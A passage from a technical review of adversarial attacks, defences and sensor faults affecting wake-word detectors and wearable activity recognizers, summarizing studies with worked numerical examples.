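Jabbeen and colleagues measured SpotOn on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with a four-core processor and 4 gigabytes of memory. Compression reduced the transformer from 28 to 3.3 megabytes and cut the time to classify a second of sound from 584 to 115 milliseconds. The mel filter takes 423 milliseconds and the fingerprint check takes 550. These steps partly overlap, and the complete system takes about 800 milliseconds.

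This is fast enough if the device processes each second of sound once. A detector with overlapping windows, such as the one described earlier that starts a new window every 500 milliseconds, would fall behind.

On a SensorTile, a wearable board with an 80 MHz processor, the transformer takes up 500 kilobytes and needs 5.2 seconds for each second of sound, even without the filter and fingerprint check. The six one-second buffers that Jabbeen and colleagues say would prevent any loss of sound could do so only for a short burst. After a minute of continuous sound, the device would have processed only about 11 seconds of it, and the backlog would keep growing. By their figure of 32 kilobytes per second of audio, the buffers would also take up 192 kilobytes, more than the board's 128 kilobytes of working memory.

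### When an adaptive attack is too weak

Even when a test lets the attacker optimize through a filter, its results can be misleading if the optimization works badly, as Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) show in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. They tested full speech recognition, with Whisper and Wav2Vec 2.0 transcribing whole sentences, rather than keyword spotting. But the same problem could affect a test of any filter that a keyword spotter uses.

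A neural audio codec compresses sound by replacing its features with the nearest entries in a fixed list. A small perturbation may disappear because the nearest entry stays the same. For the same reason, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't use it to choose a direction. If the list contains only 0 and 1, for example, inputs of 0.40 and 0.45 both become 0, so the attacker can't tell that 0.45 is closer to the point where the output changes.

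A common remedy is to run the codec normally but compute the gradient as if the codec had left the sound unchanged. Prescott and colleagues compared this with an attack that replaces the nearest entry with an average of all entries, weighted toward the closer ones. With one setting of the weights, 0.40 becomes 0.12 and 0.45 becomes 0.27, so the attacker can now see the benefit of moving upward. The researchers still score the final perturbation against the real codec.

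The first adaptive attack probably overstated how robust the codecs were. With EnCodec as the defence, an attack that ignored the codec raised Whisper's word error rate to 10.5 percent with a budget of 0.001. The adaptive attack had five times the budget but raised the error rate to only 7.1 percent. An adaptive attacker can always use the simpler attack, so the worse result suggests that the optimization failed. The same adaptive method raised the error rate to 59 percent against MP3 compression.

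The weighted-average attack did much more damage, especially with strong and medium compression. It also removed most of the apparent advantage of medium compression, which had seemed to discard the perturbation while keeping the speech. A designer relying on the simpler tests could have chosen medium compression for that advantage. Prescott and colleagues didn't tune the attack for each codec, so its results may still understate the worst case.

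Hussain and colleagues had a similar problem with the mel filter. Treating a defence as if it left the sound unchanged was enough to defeat simpler defences but not the mel filter, so they wrote a version of the filter that they could compute gradients through. A convincing test of SpotOn would need the same approach.

*Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) builds the defence into the wake-word network itself. It adds 48 fixed filters that imitate how the brain's auditory cortex responds to changing patterns of pitch and time. An attacker can compute gradients through these filters directly. In white-box tests with four attack methods, universal perturbations of the same size did less damage to this network than to an ordinary one with Amazon's published design.

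On clean audio, the filters made the network miss more wake words when the limit on false alarms was strict. At one false alarm an hour, both networks missed 5 percent of wake words, but at one every ten hours, the network with the filters missed 10 percent and the ordinary network missed 7 percent.

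## Attacks on activity recognition from worn motion sensors

Attackers can use the same gradient methods on activity recognizers as on keyword spotters. In the best-known result, published in *Adar*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2019) used white-box attacks to lower one network's accuracy from 95.1 to 3.4 percent and a convolutional network's from 93.1 to 16.8 percent.

The paper's abstract attributes the fall to 3.4 percent only to "simple evasion attacks", though people often quote it as the effect of FGSM, the one-step attack. In an online summary also titled *Adar*, Sah describes three methods, one of which takes many steps.

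The figure also comes from an attack that directly changed 561 summary features of each window, which that network received instead of sensor readings. An attack that changes each feature separately can produce combinations that no sensor data could, such as an average above the largest reading, and this attack may have relied on them. The convolutional network received the signal itself, so its fall to 16.8 percent is a better guide to the effect of altered readings.

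### From one kind of model to another

An attacker often doesn't have the weights of the recognizer they want to fool. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, tested whether perturbations made on the attacker's own model also fool a different victim model. They varied the model type, the people who supplied the training data, the sensor position and the dataset.

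The accelerometer data came from three datasets and was cut into 2.56-second windows. In UCI HAR, people wore a phone at the waist. In MHEALTH, ten people wore sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. In Daily Log, seven people wore the devices wherever they liked as they went about their normal day.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh scaled all inputs to run from −1 to 1 and tried large budgets, from 0.1 to 0.9. If an accelerometer axis reads from −2 g to 2 g, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of 0.2 g, and 0.9 allows 1.8 g. On a phone at rest, which measures only gravity, changing all three axes by these amounts gives SNRs of about 9 and −10 dB.

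In the first experiment, every model received 45 summary features per window. The attacker's model was a small neural network. The five victim models included a decision tree and a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a window by finding the most similar windows in its training data. The table gives success rates in percent for the basic iterative method, a form of PGD, with a budget of 0.5.

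| Dataset | Any wrong label, attacker's model | Any wrong label, victims | "Sitting", attacker's model | "Sitting", victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI HAR | 99.8 | 84–90 | 99.3 | 25–42 |
| MHEALTH | 97.0 | 80–86 | 98.5 | 5–72 |
| Daily Log | 89.4 | 52–80 | 92.3 | 0.1–6 |

Attacks meant to cause any wrong label usually transferred to other models, but attacks meant to produce the label "sitting" often failed. A attack of the second kind has to move a window of sensor data into the region that the victim's model labels "sitting", and that region differs between models. An attack of the first kind only has to move the window out of the region for the correct activity.

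The Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimizes the perturbation needed to change the label, transferred worst. It succeeded on at least 99.9 percent of windows against the attacker's model but on 3 to 51 percent against the others. Suppose a feature has a value of 0.40, and the label changes at 0.50 in the attacker's model and at 0.55 in the victim's. The smallest change that succeeds against the attacker's model moves the feature just past 0.50, which does not change the victim's label. A less precise attack that moves it to 0.70 changes the label in both models.

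Sah and Ghasemzadeh's results only weakly support their recommendation of nearest-neighbours classifiers and decision trees as more robust choices. On UCI HAR, the iterative attack made the nearest-neighbours classifier wrong 86 percent of the time, about the same as the other models attacked. Perturbations made on that classifier also fooled all six models, at rates of 77 to 90 percent.

### To other people, positions and datasets

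The remaining experiments used convolutional networks on raw accelerometer windows, and the attacker's and victim's networks had the same design. To test transfer between people, Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained one network on data from about half of the people in each dataset and the other on data from the rest. Untargeted attacks, which aim to cause any wrong label, transferred well on UCI HAR and MHEALTH and less well on Daily Log. Targeted attacks, which aim to cause a specific wrong label, mostly failed, and they never worked on Daily Log, even with large perturbations.

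To test transfer between sensor positions, they trained each network on data from one MHEALTH sensor. The table gives the highest success rates over all attacks and budgets and, for comparison, the victim's accuracy on unaltered windows from the attacker's sensor, all as percentages.

| Attacker's sensor → victim's sensor | Victim's accuracy on the attacker's unaltered windows | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
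|---|---|---|---|
| Chest → ankle | 19 | 40 | about 0 |
| Wrist → chest | 24 | over 90 | 80 |
| Ankle → wrist | 20 | 98 | 0 |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that attacks transfer better between sensors that are close together on the body. The chosen-label results fit this conclusion, but the 98 percent transfer rate from ankle to wrist does not. They also tested each pair of sensors in only one direction, so the evidence for any rule about distance is weak.

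The success rates are hard to interpret. Sah and Ghasemzadeh define success as any label other than the correct one. By that definition, unaltered chest windows would already count as successes against the ankle network 81 percent of the time, yet some attacks scored close to zero. The scores must measure something else, perhaps only how often the perturbation changed the prediction. A low score would then mean that the perturbation had little effect, not that the network's predictions were correct.

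This experiment also gave the ankle network altered windows of chest data. A real attacker would more likely compute a perturbation on chest data and add it to the ankle sensor's own readings, which this experiment did not test.

Transfer between datasets depended heavily on the budget and on which datasets the two networks used. This table shows how often, in percent, the best of five attacks caused any wrong label.

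| Attacker's dataset → victim's dataset | Budget 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI HAR → MHEALTH | 0.2 | 1.0 | 13 | 40 |
| Daily Log → UCI HAR | 25 | 39 | 51 | 83 |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh describe transfer between datasets as very low, which is true of the first row but not the second. Attacks meant to produce the label "sitting" never worked from UCI HAR to MHEALTH and worked at most 12 percent of the time from Daily Log to UCI HAR.

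A larger budget sometimes made a chosen-label attack transfer worse. When the budget rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the iterative attack's success on the Daily Log network rose from 52 to 97 percent, but on the UCI HAR network it fell from 12 to 4 percent. The attack seems to have used the extra budget on details that only the attacker's network responded to.

### Why some transfers fail

Sah and Ghasemzadeh explain their results with a theory from image recognition. Networks trained on similar data learn some of the same fragile patterns. These patterns help them classify normal inputs, but a small perturbation can change them. Whether a perturbation transfers from the attacker's model to another depends on whether both models learned the pattern it exploits.

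To gauge how much the two models had in common, they measured how accurately the victim's model classified the attacker's unaltered data. Across their main cases, chosen-label attacks were more successful when this accuracy was higher.

Shared patterns probably matter, but the victim network's accuracy on the attacker's data seems to be a poor measure of them. In the MHEALTH experiment with different people, that accuracy was 81 percent, but chosen-label attacks failed. When the attacks went from wrist to chest, accuracy was only 24 percent, but chosen-label attacks succeeded up to 80 percent of the time.

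Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend training on private data so that an attacker can't build a similar model. This could help against an attacker who has only public datasets, but one who can query the recognizer can label their own recordings with its predictions and train a substitute on those. Sah and Ghasemzadeh describe this strategy but don't test it.

The suggestion that larger datasets give more protection is also uncertain. Daily Log was the largest of the three datasets and usually the hardest to attack, but it was also the only one recorded in everyday life and without noise filtering.

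### An attacker who controls one device

Many recognizers combine several devices, and an attacker may be able to compromise only one. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) tested this case on MHEALTH in the peer-reviewed study *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*. Their recognizer takes ten seconds of data from the chest, wrist and ankle devices and detects each of the 12 activities at least 93 percent of the time.

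The attacker controls the ankle device, which supplies 9 of the 23 channels, and can't see or change the others. At each moment t, the recognizer receives

x′ₜ = xₜ + B ∘ G(B ∘ x₀, …, B ∘ xₜ)

where xₜ contains the true readings from all devices. B is a list with a 1 for each ankle channel and a 0 for every other channel, and ∘ multiplies the lists entry by entry. G is a network that produces the perturbation. The first B keeps the perturbation out of the other devices, and the B inside G hides their readings from the attacker. G uses only readings up to the present, so it could run on the ankle device as the person moves.

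To train G, the attacker needs the recognizer's weights and some knowledge of the other two devices' readings. Kurniawan and colleagues tried three levels of this knowledge. In the best case for the attacker, G trained on the true readings from all three devices, although it received only the ankle readings during the attack. In the other two cases, a second network estimated the chest and wrist readings from the ankle readings. It was trained on data from five people in one case and three in the other.

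When the attacker had the best knowledge, the attack produced the chosen label more than half the time for every pair of activities. It always got arm raises labeled as knee bends, and it was least successful at getting jogging labeled as running. The attack succeeded less often when it used estimated readings, and less often still when the estimator was trained on data from only three people. The attacker could still usually get arm raises labeled as walking, but mostly failed to get them labeled as jogging or jumping.

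Kurniawan and colleagues then calculated how much each channel contributed to the false labels. The ankle channels contributed most to the false label of walking, so errors in predicting the chest and wrist readings mattered little. Other false labels depended on the altered ankle readings in combination with the true readings from the other devices, so the attacker has to predict those true readings well.

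The tests use heavily overlapping windows of data from two people, so the rates could differ for other people. The size of the perturbation is unclear because Kurniawan and colleagues list an epsilon of 0.3 but don't give its units or say whether it limits the perturbation.

The two uncompromised devices didn't protect the recognizer because a single network combines all the channels, and nothing limits how strongly the ankle channels can affect the result. A vote among three separate networks, one for each device, would impose a limit, as in the EKOS defence for wake words, but it would reduce accuracy. With the chest device alone, Kurniawan and colleagues' network detected only 48 percent of standing windows. If a compromised ankle device always voted for another activity, the chest and wrist networks would both have to be right, so the vote could detect at most 48 percent of standing windows.

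### Success rates by sensor

Kurniawan and colleagues attacked only the ankle sensor. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, tests a white-box attack on each MHEALTH sensor separately, changing only that sensor's channels. The table shows how often the attack produced the label the attacker chose.

| Sensor attacked | Success (percent) |
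|---|---|
| Ankle accelerometer | 99.83 |
| Wrist accelerometer | 99.50 |
| Chest accelerometer | 97.83 |
| Gyroscopes on ankle and wrist | 96.67–99.00 |
| Magnetometers on ankle and wrist | 91.00–95.50 |
| Heart sensor (ECG) on chest | 92.33 |

The budget was 0.6 for inputs that run from 0 to 1, so the attacker could change any reading between 0.4 and 0.6 to any valid value. This is closer to replacing a sensor's signal than to disturbing it slightly. Nearly every attack succeeded, so the ranking of the sensors may not hold at smaller budgets.

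The preprint describes its perturbations as only 1.7 percent of the data range, but it gets that figure by dividing an l2 norm over a whole window by the range of individual readings. It also reports the recognizer's clean accuracy as 94.3 percent in one place and 98.22 percent in another.

Perturbations made for one sensor succeeded 28 to 42 percent of the time on another sensor of the same type, and about 3 percent of the time on a different type. The preprint therefore suggests that a defence could check whether the sensors agree.

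### Finding the compromised device

In the preprint *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues (2023) propose a way to find the sensors used in an attack. They train a recognizer that still works when some channels are missing. If the remaining channels can't distinguish two activities, it gives both a high score. They run the recognizer once with all the devices and once without each device in turn, and flag a device if leaving it out sharply changes the score of the predicted activity.

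On average, the method found 92 percent of the compromised sensors, and 72 percent of the sensors it flagged were compromised. Kurniawan and colleagues argue that an attacker can't avoid detection, because a successful attack has to make the result depend on the compromised device.

Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata's later paper, *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, suggests an exception. It used the same kind of network to find which activities become hard to distinguish without each device. Without the ankle device, the network gave climbing stairs an average score of 0.91 when the person was walking. Without the wrist device, it gave standing a score of 0.97 when the person was sitting. These scores overstate real confusion, because training penalized the network far more for missing the true activity than for including a wrong one.

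Suppose an attacker uses the ankle device to make the system classify walking as climbing stairs with a score of 0.95. When the defence leaves out that device, the score for climbing stairs would still be about 0.91, a change so small that the defence probably wouldn't flag the ankle device. Even if it did, the system couldn't reliably distinguish the two activities using the remaining devices. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend adding sensors until the system can distinguish every important pair of activities with any one device left out.

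### How an attacker could change the readings

The digital attacks require an attacker who can write chosen values into the recognizer's input. Malicious software on the phone or server that collects the readings could do this for every channel. Malicious software on a single wearable could alter only that device's channels, and so could an attacker with access to its radio link if the messages have no cryptographic protection. Kurniawan and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered sensor data by tampering with a device's software or, with physical access, its hardware.

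Software that relays readings can also avoid the timing problem that limits attacks on live speech. If a delay of a few seconds would go unnoticed, the software can hold back a window of readings, compute a perturbation from the whole window and then send on the perturbed readings. Overlapping windows still complicate the attack.

An attacker who controls every channel may not need an adversarial example, because they could send an old recording of the person sitting. Small perturbations matter for images and sound because a person might notice large ones, but hardly anyone looks at accelerometer data. In activity recognition, perturbations need to be small to get past automatic checks, so a realistic perturbation budget depends on what those checks can detect. None of these attack studies sets its budget that way.

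An attacker can use sound to alter the readings without access to the software. A MEMS accelerometer, the kind in phones and watches, contains a microscopic weight on springs and measures acceleration from how far the weight moves. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel and colleagues showed that sound at the weight's natural frequency can shake it and produce false readings.

That frequency is usually thousands of vibrations a second, far faster than any human movement, but sampling can make it look like a slow signal. If a 5,002 Hz tone shakes the weight and the device takes 50 readings a second, the weight completes 100.04 vibrations between readings. Each reading then comes slightly later in the vibration cycle than the last, and the readings trace a false 2 Hz oscillation, close to the rhythm of walking. A good filter before the sampling step prevents this by removing the tone.

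Encrypting or signing the data doesn't protect against attacks that use sound, because the sensor readings are already false when the device processes them. An article in Communications of the ACM makes this point about sensors in general, warning that a secure processor will sign false sensor data.

The table compares these routes with the attacks in the experiments.

| Route | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change | Closest experiment |
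|---|---|---|---|
| Software that collects all readings | All channels | Any reading, exactly | Sah and Ghasemzadeh, on raw signals |
| One device, or its unprotected radio link | That device's channels | That device's readings, exactly | Kurniawan and colleagues |
| Sound near the sensor | Usually nothing | A rough oscillation in one sensor | None |

An attacker using sound can choose little more than the pitch, loudness and timing of a tone. In the digital attack on one MHEALTH accelerometer, the attacker sees the whole window and then sets 1,500 values separately, 500 on each of three axes. Sound must also reach the sensor through clothing or a case, and the right pitch differs between sensors. The perturbations in *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* lie mostly below 5 Hz. Sound can produce readings at those frequencies when the sensor samples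 it, but matching the frequency isn't enough to reproduce the perturbations' shape.

The high success rates of digital attacks are therefore weak evidence that attacks using sound would work. A better test would optimize only the tone's few settings, much as the musical attack on Alexa adjusted only the pitch and volume of notes, and would do so across many people and starting times. An attacker might do better by simply imitating another activity, such as by adding a false walking rhythm to the readings of someone who is sitting still.

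### WearGuard

*WearGuard*, a November 2025 workshop paper, describes a two-part defence for activity recognizers. The first part is a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It is trained to turn perturbed signals into clean ones, under the supervision of several teacher networks. The second part keeps the recognizer's internal representation consistent over time and preserves the relationships between activities.

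WearGuard recovered more than 85 percent of clean accuracy under four common attacks, across several datasets and network designs. A recognizer with 95 percent clean accuracy would therefore be at least about 81 percent accurate under attack.

The abstract doesn't describe any of the four attacks as adaptive, which matters as much here as it does for SpotOn's mel filter. Suppose a window has two readings, a and b, and a recognizer reports walking when z = 3a − b − 1.05 is above zero. For a clean window with a = b = 0.6, z is 0.15. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 0.1 and ignores the defence lowers a to 0.5 and raises b to 0.7, which makes z = −0.25. If an autoencoder then replaces both readings with their average, they return to 0.6 and the recognizer reports walking again. But an attacker who knows about the averaging lowers both readings to 0.5. The autoencoder leaves them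 unchanged, so z is −0.05 and the recognizer doesn't report walking.

A real autoencoder is more complicated, but it also has to preserve genuine movement, so a perturbation that resembles movement is likely to pass through it. An adequate test of WearGuard would optimize perturbations through both of its parts at once.

Adversarial training adds no separate filter that such a test could miss, but it has reduced accuracy on clean motion data. In 2019 experiments by Sah and Ghasemzadeh, it improved a network's robustness by 49.1 percent in the worst case and reduced its accuracy on clean windows by 13.2 percent. The small keyword spotters trained with TRADES lost far less accuracy, but the perturbations were much smaller than in most of the motion experiments.

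## Background noise and faulty or displaced sensors

Most errors in keyword spotting and activity recognition happen without an attacker. A fan drowns out part of the wake word, a battery runs out, or someone puts a sensor back on upside down. Researchers test for these problems by applying random noise or simulated faults to many recordings and averaging the results, whereas an attacker searches for the change that does the most harm to one recording.

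### Wake words in noise

Xi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NTC-KWS*, measured how often small detectors find the phrase "Hey Snips" in noise. They mixed recordings of the phrase with music, restaurant noise and other background sounds at fixed signal-to-noise ratios, and compared the detectors at a limit of 0.05 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 hours. The test for false alarms used about 97 hours of speech without the phrase, so this limit allows fewer than five false alarms, and a few unusual recordings could shift the results.

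For each short stretch of audio, the baseline network estimates the probability of each of 70 speech sounds. A search then finds a path through these estimates that matches the wake phrase. Loud noise can add a false sound in the middle of the phrase or mask a real one, and either can prevent the search from finding that path.

NTC-KWS adds two kinds of wildcard to the search. One absorbs extra noise between two speech sounds, and the other replaces a sound that noise has masked or distorted. A wildcard's probability is the average over all the speech sounds, so wildcards are most useful where no single sound stands out. The search discards any path made only of wildcards. The table gives recall in percent.

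| SNR | No wildcards | Wildcards in the search only | Wildcards in training and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 98.3 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| 15 dB | 97.5 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| 10 dB | 95.8 | 96.2 | 97.6 |
| 5 dB | 90.2 | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| 0 dB | 75.1 | 79.8 | 83.4 |
| −5 dB | 41.6 | 52.0 | 56.6 |

As the SNR falls from 10 dB to −5 dB, the baseline's miss rate rises from 4.2 percent to 58.4 percent, more than doubling with each 5 dB drop. The wildcards help most in the loudest noise, and they help even at −5 dB, although the training recordings had SNRs between 0 and 20 dB. Using wildcards only in training makes almost no difference.

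The gains may be somewhat too high because Xi and colleagues adjusted the wildcards' weights using the test recordings. With too much weight on the wildcard for masked sounds, recall at −5 dB fell to 40.0 percent, below the baseline. The training and test noise also came from the same collection, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of noise.

A search that tolerates missing sounds might also be easier to trigger on purpose, since an attacker would have to imitate less of the phrase. The limit on false alarms covers only ordinary speech and noise, so it doesn't rule this out.

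### Distance from the microphone

Speech reaching the microphone gets weaker as the speaker moves away, while the background noise stays about the same. Without echoes, the amplitude of speech is inversely proportional to distance, so speaking from ten times as far away lowers the SNR by 20 dB. If a voice has an SNR of 20 dB at half a metre from the device, it has about 10 dB at 1.6 metres and 0 dB at 5 metres. Based on the figures above, the detector with wildcards in training and search would find 98.7, 97.6 and 83.4 percent of the phrases at these three distances.

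This is only an estimate, because Xi and colleagues mixed the noise in digitally and did not vary the distance. In a real room, echoes add to the energy of distant speech but also smear one speech sound into the next, so recall at 5 metres could be higher or lower than this.

### Adversarial examples as training data

Developers usually prepare a spotter for noise by adding noise to its training recordings. In 2019, Wang and colleagues (not the group behind VSMask) added adversarial examples instead. According to López-Espejo and colleagues, the method uses FGSM to perturb recordings against a trained spotter, then trains the spotter further on the perturbed recordings. This greatly reduced both missed keywords and false alarms.

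Wang and colleagues then replaced the extra examples with an adversarial penalty in the loss, an approach that TRADES also uses. In a small convolutional network, the penalty worked better than the adversarial examples on noisy speech and on speech recorded far from the microphone.

Both methods make the network's scores change more gradually as the input changes. A network trained on too few recordings can give one recording of a keyword a high score and a nearly identical recording a low one. Ordinary noise sometimes produces such a low-scoring recording by chance, so removing these sudden drops can prevent errors caused by noise as well as by attacks.

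The improvement on noisy and distant speech doesn't show that the spotters resist an attacker. An attacker would compute new perturbations against the retrained network, probably using many steps instead of one. In the two-band example from the first section, FGSM failed to remove the keyword, but PGD succeeded within the same budget. A network trained only against FGSM could have many weaknesses of this kind and still handle noise better.

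### Five ways for a motion sensor to fail

Faults in motion sensors often remove data instead of adding noise. In *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data*, Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026) simulate five such failures and use them to train and test several baselines and an activity recognizer called MCSTN.

Their most detailed results are for Opportunity, a dataset with 113 channels from 19 worn devices. The table shows how many points each failure took off the macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for each activity, on a scale from 0 to 100. In every case, 30 percent of the data was missing.

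| Failure | What goes missing | Points lost, transformer | Points lost, MCSTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Scattered single readings | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Temporal block | All readings from a channel, sensor or device for a stretch of time | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Axis | Individual channels, for the whole window | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Modality | Whole sensors, such as one device's gyroscope | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Node | Whole devices, as when a battery runs out | 5.6 | 3.4 |

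The same amount of missing data does far more harm in some patterns than in others. When a single reading is missing, its neighbours a thirtieth of a second away supply nearly the same information, but when an axis is missing for the whole window, the recognizer has to infer the movement from other channels.

With each window, MCSTN receives a mask, a table of ones and zeros that marks which readings arrived. It needs the mask because standardization sets each channel's average to zero, so a gap filled with zeros would otherwise look like real data. Removing the mask lowered MCSTN's score from 91.6 to 83.2 when whole sensors were missing, but hardly changed it when whole devices were missing.

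During training, a teacher copy of the network receives the complete window. MCSTN receives two damaged versions of that window and learns to produce an internal representation similar to the teacher's. This resembles the distillation in VIC-KD, with missing data in place of adversarial perturbations. The device runs only the finished network, which has fewer than a million weights.

### Average and worst scores on PAMAP2

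PAMAP2 has only three devices. Fan and colleagues tested each failure at three severity levels, with 30 percent of the data missing at the middle level. In the next table, the average is over the five failures and a mixture of them, all at the middle level. The worst score is the lowest for any single failure at any level. DeepConvLSTM combines convolutional and recurrent layers, and BRITS estimates the missing readings before a network classifies the window.

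| Recognizer | Complete data | Average with failures | Worst single failure | Mixed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvLSTM | 89.3 | 88.6 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| BRITS | 93.2 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| MCSTN | 94.9 | 94.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

MCSTN had the highest score in every column, but on this dataset that reflects general accuracy more than robustness. Its score fell 2.2 points between complete data and its worst failure, while BRITS lost 1.1. MCSTN's lead shrank from 1.7 points on complete data to 0.3 with mixed failures. Fan and colleagues tested on a single person from PAMAP2, so differences this small could easily change with another person.

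Scores fell further where there were fewer sensors to make up for the missing data. WISDM, recorded by a phone in a pocket, has only the three channels of one accelerometer. On WISDM, MCSTN's worst score was 6.6 points below its score on complete data, and DeepConvLSTM's was 11.9 points below.

All the recognizers in the table were trained on the same kinds of failure they were tested on. On Opportunity, this training raised the average score on data with failures by 1.0 point for BRITS, 3.5 for MCSTN and 4.6 for DeepConvLSTM. Matched training also works for noise. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) describes a competition entry that scored well above the baseline after training with noise matched to the test data. A developer who doesn't know which faults will occur can't match the training so closely.

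The Opportunity dataset also contains real gaps, which researchers commonly fill by interpolation. When Fan and colleagues left the gaps unfilled and retrained the recognizers, MCSTN lost 2.2 points and DeepConvLSTM lost 6.4, even without simulated failures.

Fan and colleagues did not test drift (a slow change in a sensor's zero point), clipping (movement beyond the range the sensor can measure), calibration errors or unsynchronized clocks. With these faults, readings still arrive on schedule but are wrong, so the mask would not mark any as missing.

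### Clocks that drift apart

A recognizer that combines data from several devices treats readings with the same time stamp as simultaneous. But each device has its own clock, and no two clocks run at exactly the same speed. *NiMBaLWear analytics pipeline for wearable sensors* reports measurements from 126 people who wore several devices. The clocks drifted by an average of 2.51 seconds a day, with a standard deviation of 3.81, so some drifted much faster.

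*Broken time, stable models?* (Kostolani, Wolling and colleagues, 2026) examines how well activity recognizers withstand this loss of synchronization. An earlier simulation by three of the same researchers, *Impact of Time Discrepancies on Machine Learning Performance* (Wolling, Kostolani and colleagues, 2025), suggests how much timing mismatch between devices is acceptable. The researchers shifted recordings from different devices relative to one another, and stretched or compressed them to imitate clocks that run at different speeds. The recognizer was a convolutional network that divides a recording into activities.

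After 30,025 training and validation runs, Wolling and colleagues concluded that training data should not contain timing offsets larger than 150 milliseconds. Offsets beyond 300 milliseconds could significantly reduce performance on everyday activities. At the average drift of 2.51 seconds a day, two devices that start synchronized would be 150 milliseconds apart after about an hour and a half and 300 milliseconds apart after about three hours. A system worn all day therefore has to synchronize its clocks repeatedly, unless it uses only one device.

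These offsets are very large by the measures used for attacks. If a walker's arm swings once a second, a 300-millisecond shift changes the signal by up to 1.6 times the amplitude of the swing, an SNR of about −4 dB. But each device's signal keeps its normal shape, and only the timing between devices is wrong, which helps explain why a recognizer can largely tolerate such a shift.

### A sensor put back differently

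A strap-on sensor that someone takes off and puts back can face a different way, so the same movement appears on different axes. Tang trained a recognizer on REALDISP recordings made with correctly placed sensors, then tested it on recordings in which 15 people had each attached three sensors themselves. It was right 58.4 percent of the time for people in its training data and 54.7 percent for new people.

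Tang's method, REFIT, corrects the axes without retraining the recognizer or asking the user to label anything. For each sensor, it tries the 24 ways of turning a box-shaped device and chooses the one that makes the user's data most like the training data. It measures the mismatch for a turn Q as

D(Q) = ‖Qm′ − m‖² / ‖m‖² + two similar terms for the covariances

Here m is the average acceleration in the training data and m′ is the user's. The covariances describe how the accelerometer's and gyroscope's axes vary together. Suppose the training average is (1, 2, 9.5) and the user's is (−1, 2, −9.5), in metres per second squared. Without a correction, the first term is (4 + 0 + 361) / 95.25 = 3.8. Rotating the data 180 degrees about the second axis reverses the signs of the other two components and lowers the term to zero.

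REFIT then recomputes the averages and variances that the recognizer uses to standardize its internal values. For new people on REALDISP, this step alone raised accuracy from 54.7 to 80.8 percent, and also turning the axes raised it to 95.5 percent. Tang tried other methods that adapt the recognizer without turning the axes, and the best of them reached 82.7 percent.

Correcting the axes mattered more when every sensor was rotated. Tang simulated this with data from 116 people in eight datasets, adding up to 20 degrees of misalignment. REFIT reached 86.1 percent accuracy, and the next best method reached 38.4 percent. When the sensors could be at any angle, REFIT's accuracy fell to 64.0 percent because none of its 24 rotations matched exactly.

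Moving a sensor to the opposite arm or leg also mirrors the movement, so REFIT searches 48 transformations instead of 24. Across five datasets, REFIT raised accuracy from 44.2 to 70.5 percent. Using the correct labels to choose the best transformation would have given 75.1 percent.

Changing the axes of the sensor data cannot correct for a sensor worn on the wrong body part, because an ankle and a wrist move differently. When Tang tested a recognizer on data from a different part of the body, this correction raised accuracy only from 25.7 to 27.4 percent. REFIT therefore estimates the corrected recognizer's accuracy from the confidence of its predictions, and can prompt the user to put the sensor back properly. In one analysis, a rule based on this estimate kept 85 percent of the successful corrections and rejected 95 percent of the failed ones.

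REFIT also needs data from several activities, which a live stream may take a long time to supply. On one dataset, REFIT reached 85.1 percent accuracy with 256 windows drawn at random from a recording but only 50.1 percent with the same number from a continuous stretch of about 21 minutes.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Tests with noise and faults measure average-case robustness. If P is a distribution of faults and δ is the change a fault makes to a window x, the quantity of interest is

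average-case error = the probability that f(x + δ) is wrong, for random x and random δ from P

Worst-case robustness concerns every perturbation within a budget ε, however unlikely:

worst-case error = the probability, for random x, that some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε makes f(x + δ) wrong

Even the "worst" score on PAMAP2 is an average-case result in this sense. It is the lowest of 15 scores (five failures at three levels), each measured over many windows. Fan and colleagues did not search for the most harmful failure in each window.

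A recognizer can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Suppose a window has 100 readings, all equal to 0.3, and a recognizer reports walking when its score is above zero. The score is the average of all the readings plus three times the difference between the average of the odd-numbered readings and the average of the even-numbered ones. On the clean window, the difference is zero, so the score is 0.3.

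If 30 readings in 100 are lost at random and replaced by zeros, the score falls to about 0.21, give or take 0.08, and the recognizer still reports walking about 99 percent of the time. An attacker who subtracts 0.06 from every odd reading and adds 0.06 to every even one lowers the score to 0.3 − 3 × 0.12 = −0.06, and the recognizer no longer reports walking. The lost readings are a much larger perturbation than the attack, with an SNR of about 5 dB compared with 14 dB.

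A simpler recognizer that uses only the average of the readings has the opposite problem. An attacker can't change its answer on this window without altering some reading by at least 0.3. But if a user accidentally turns the sensor upside down and every reading becomes −0.3, the recognizer fails every time. That change is twice as large as the one an attacker would need.

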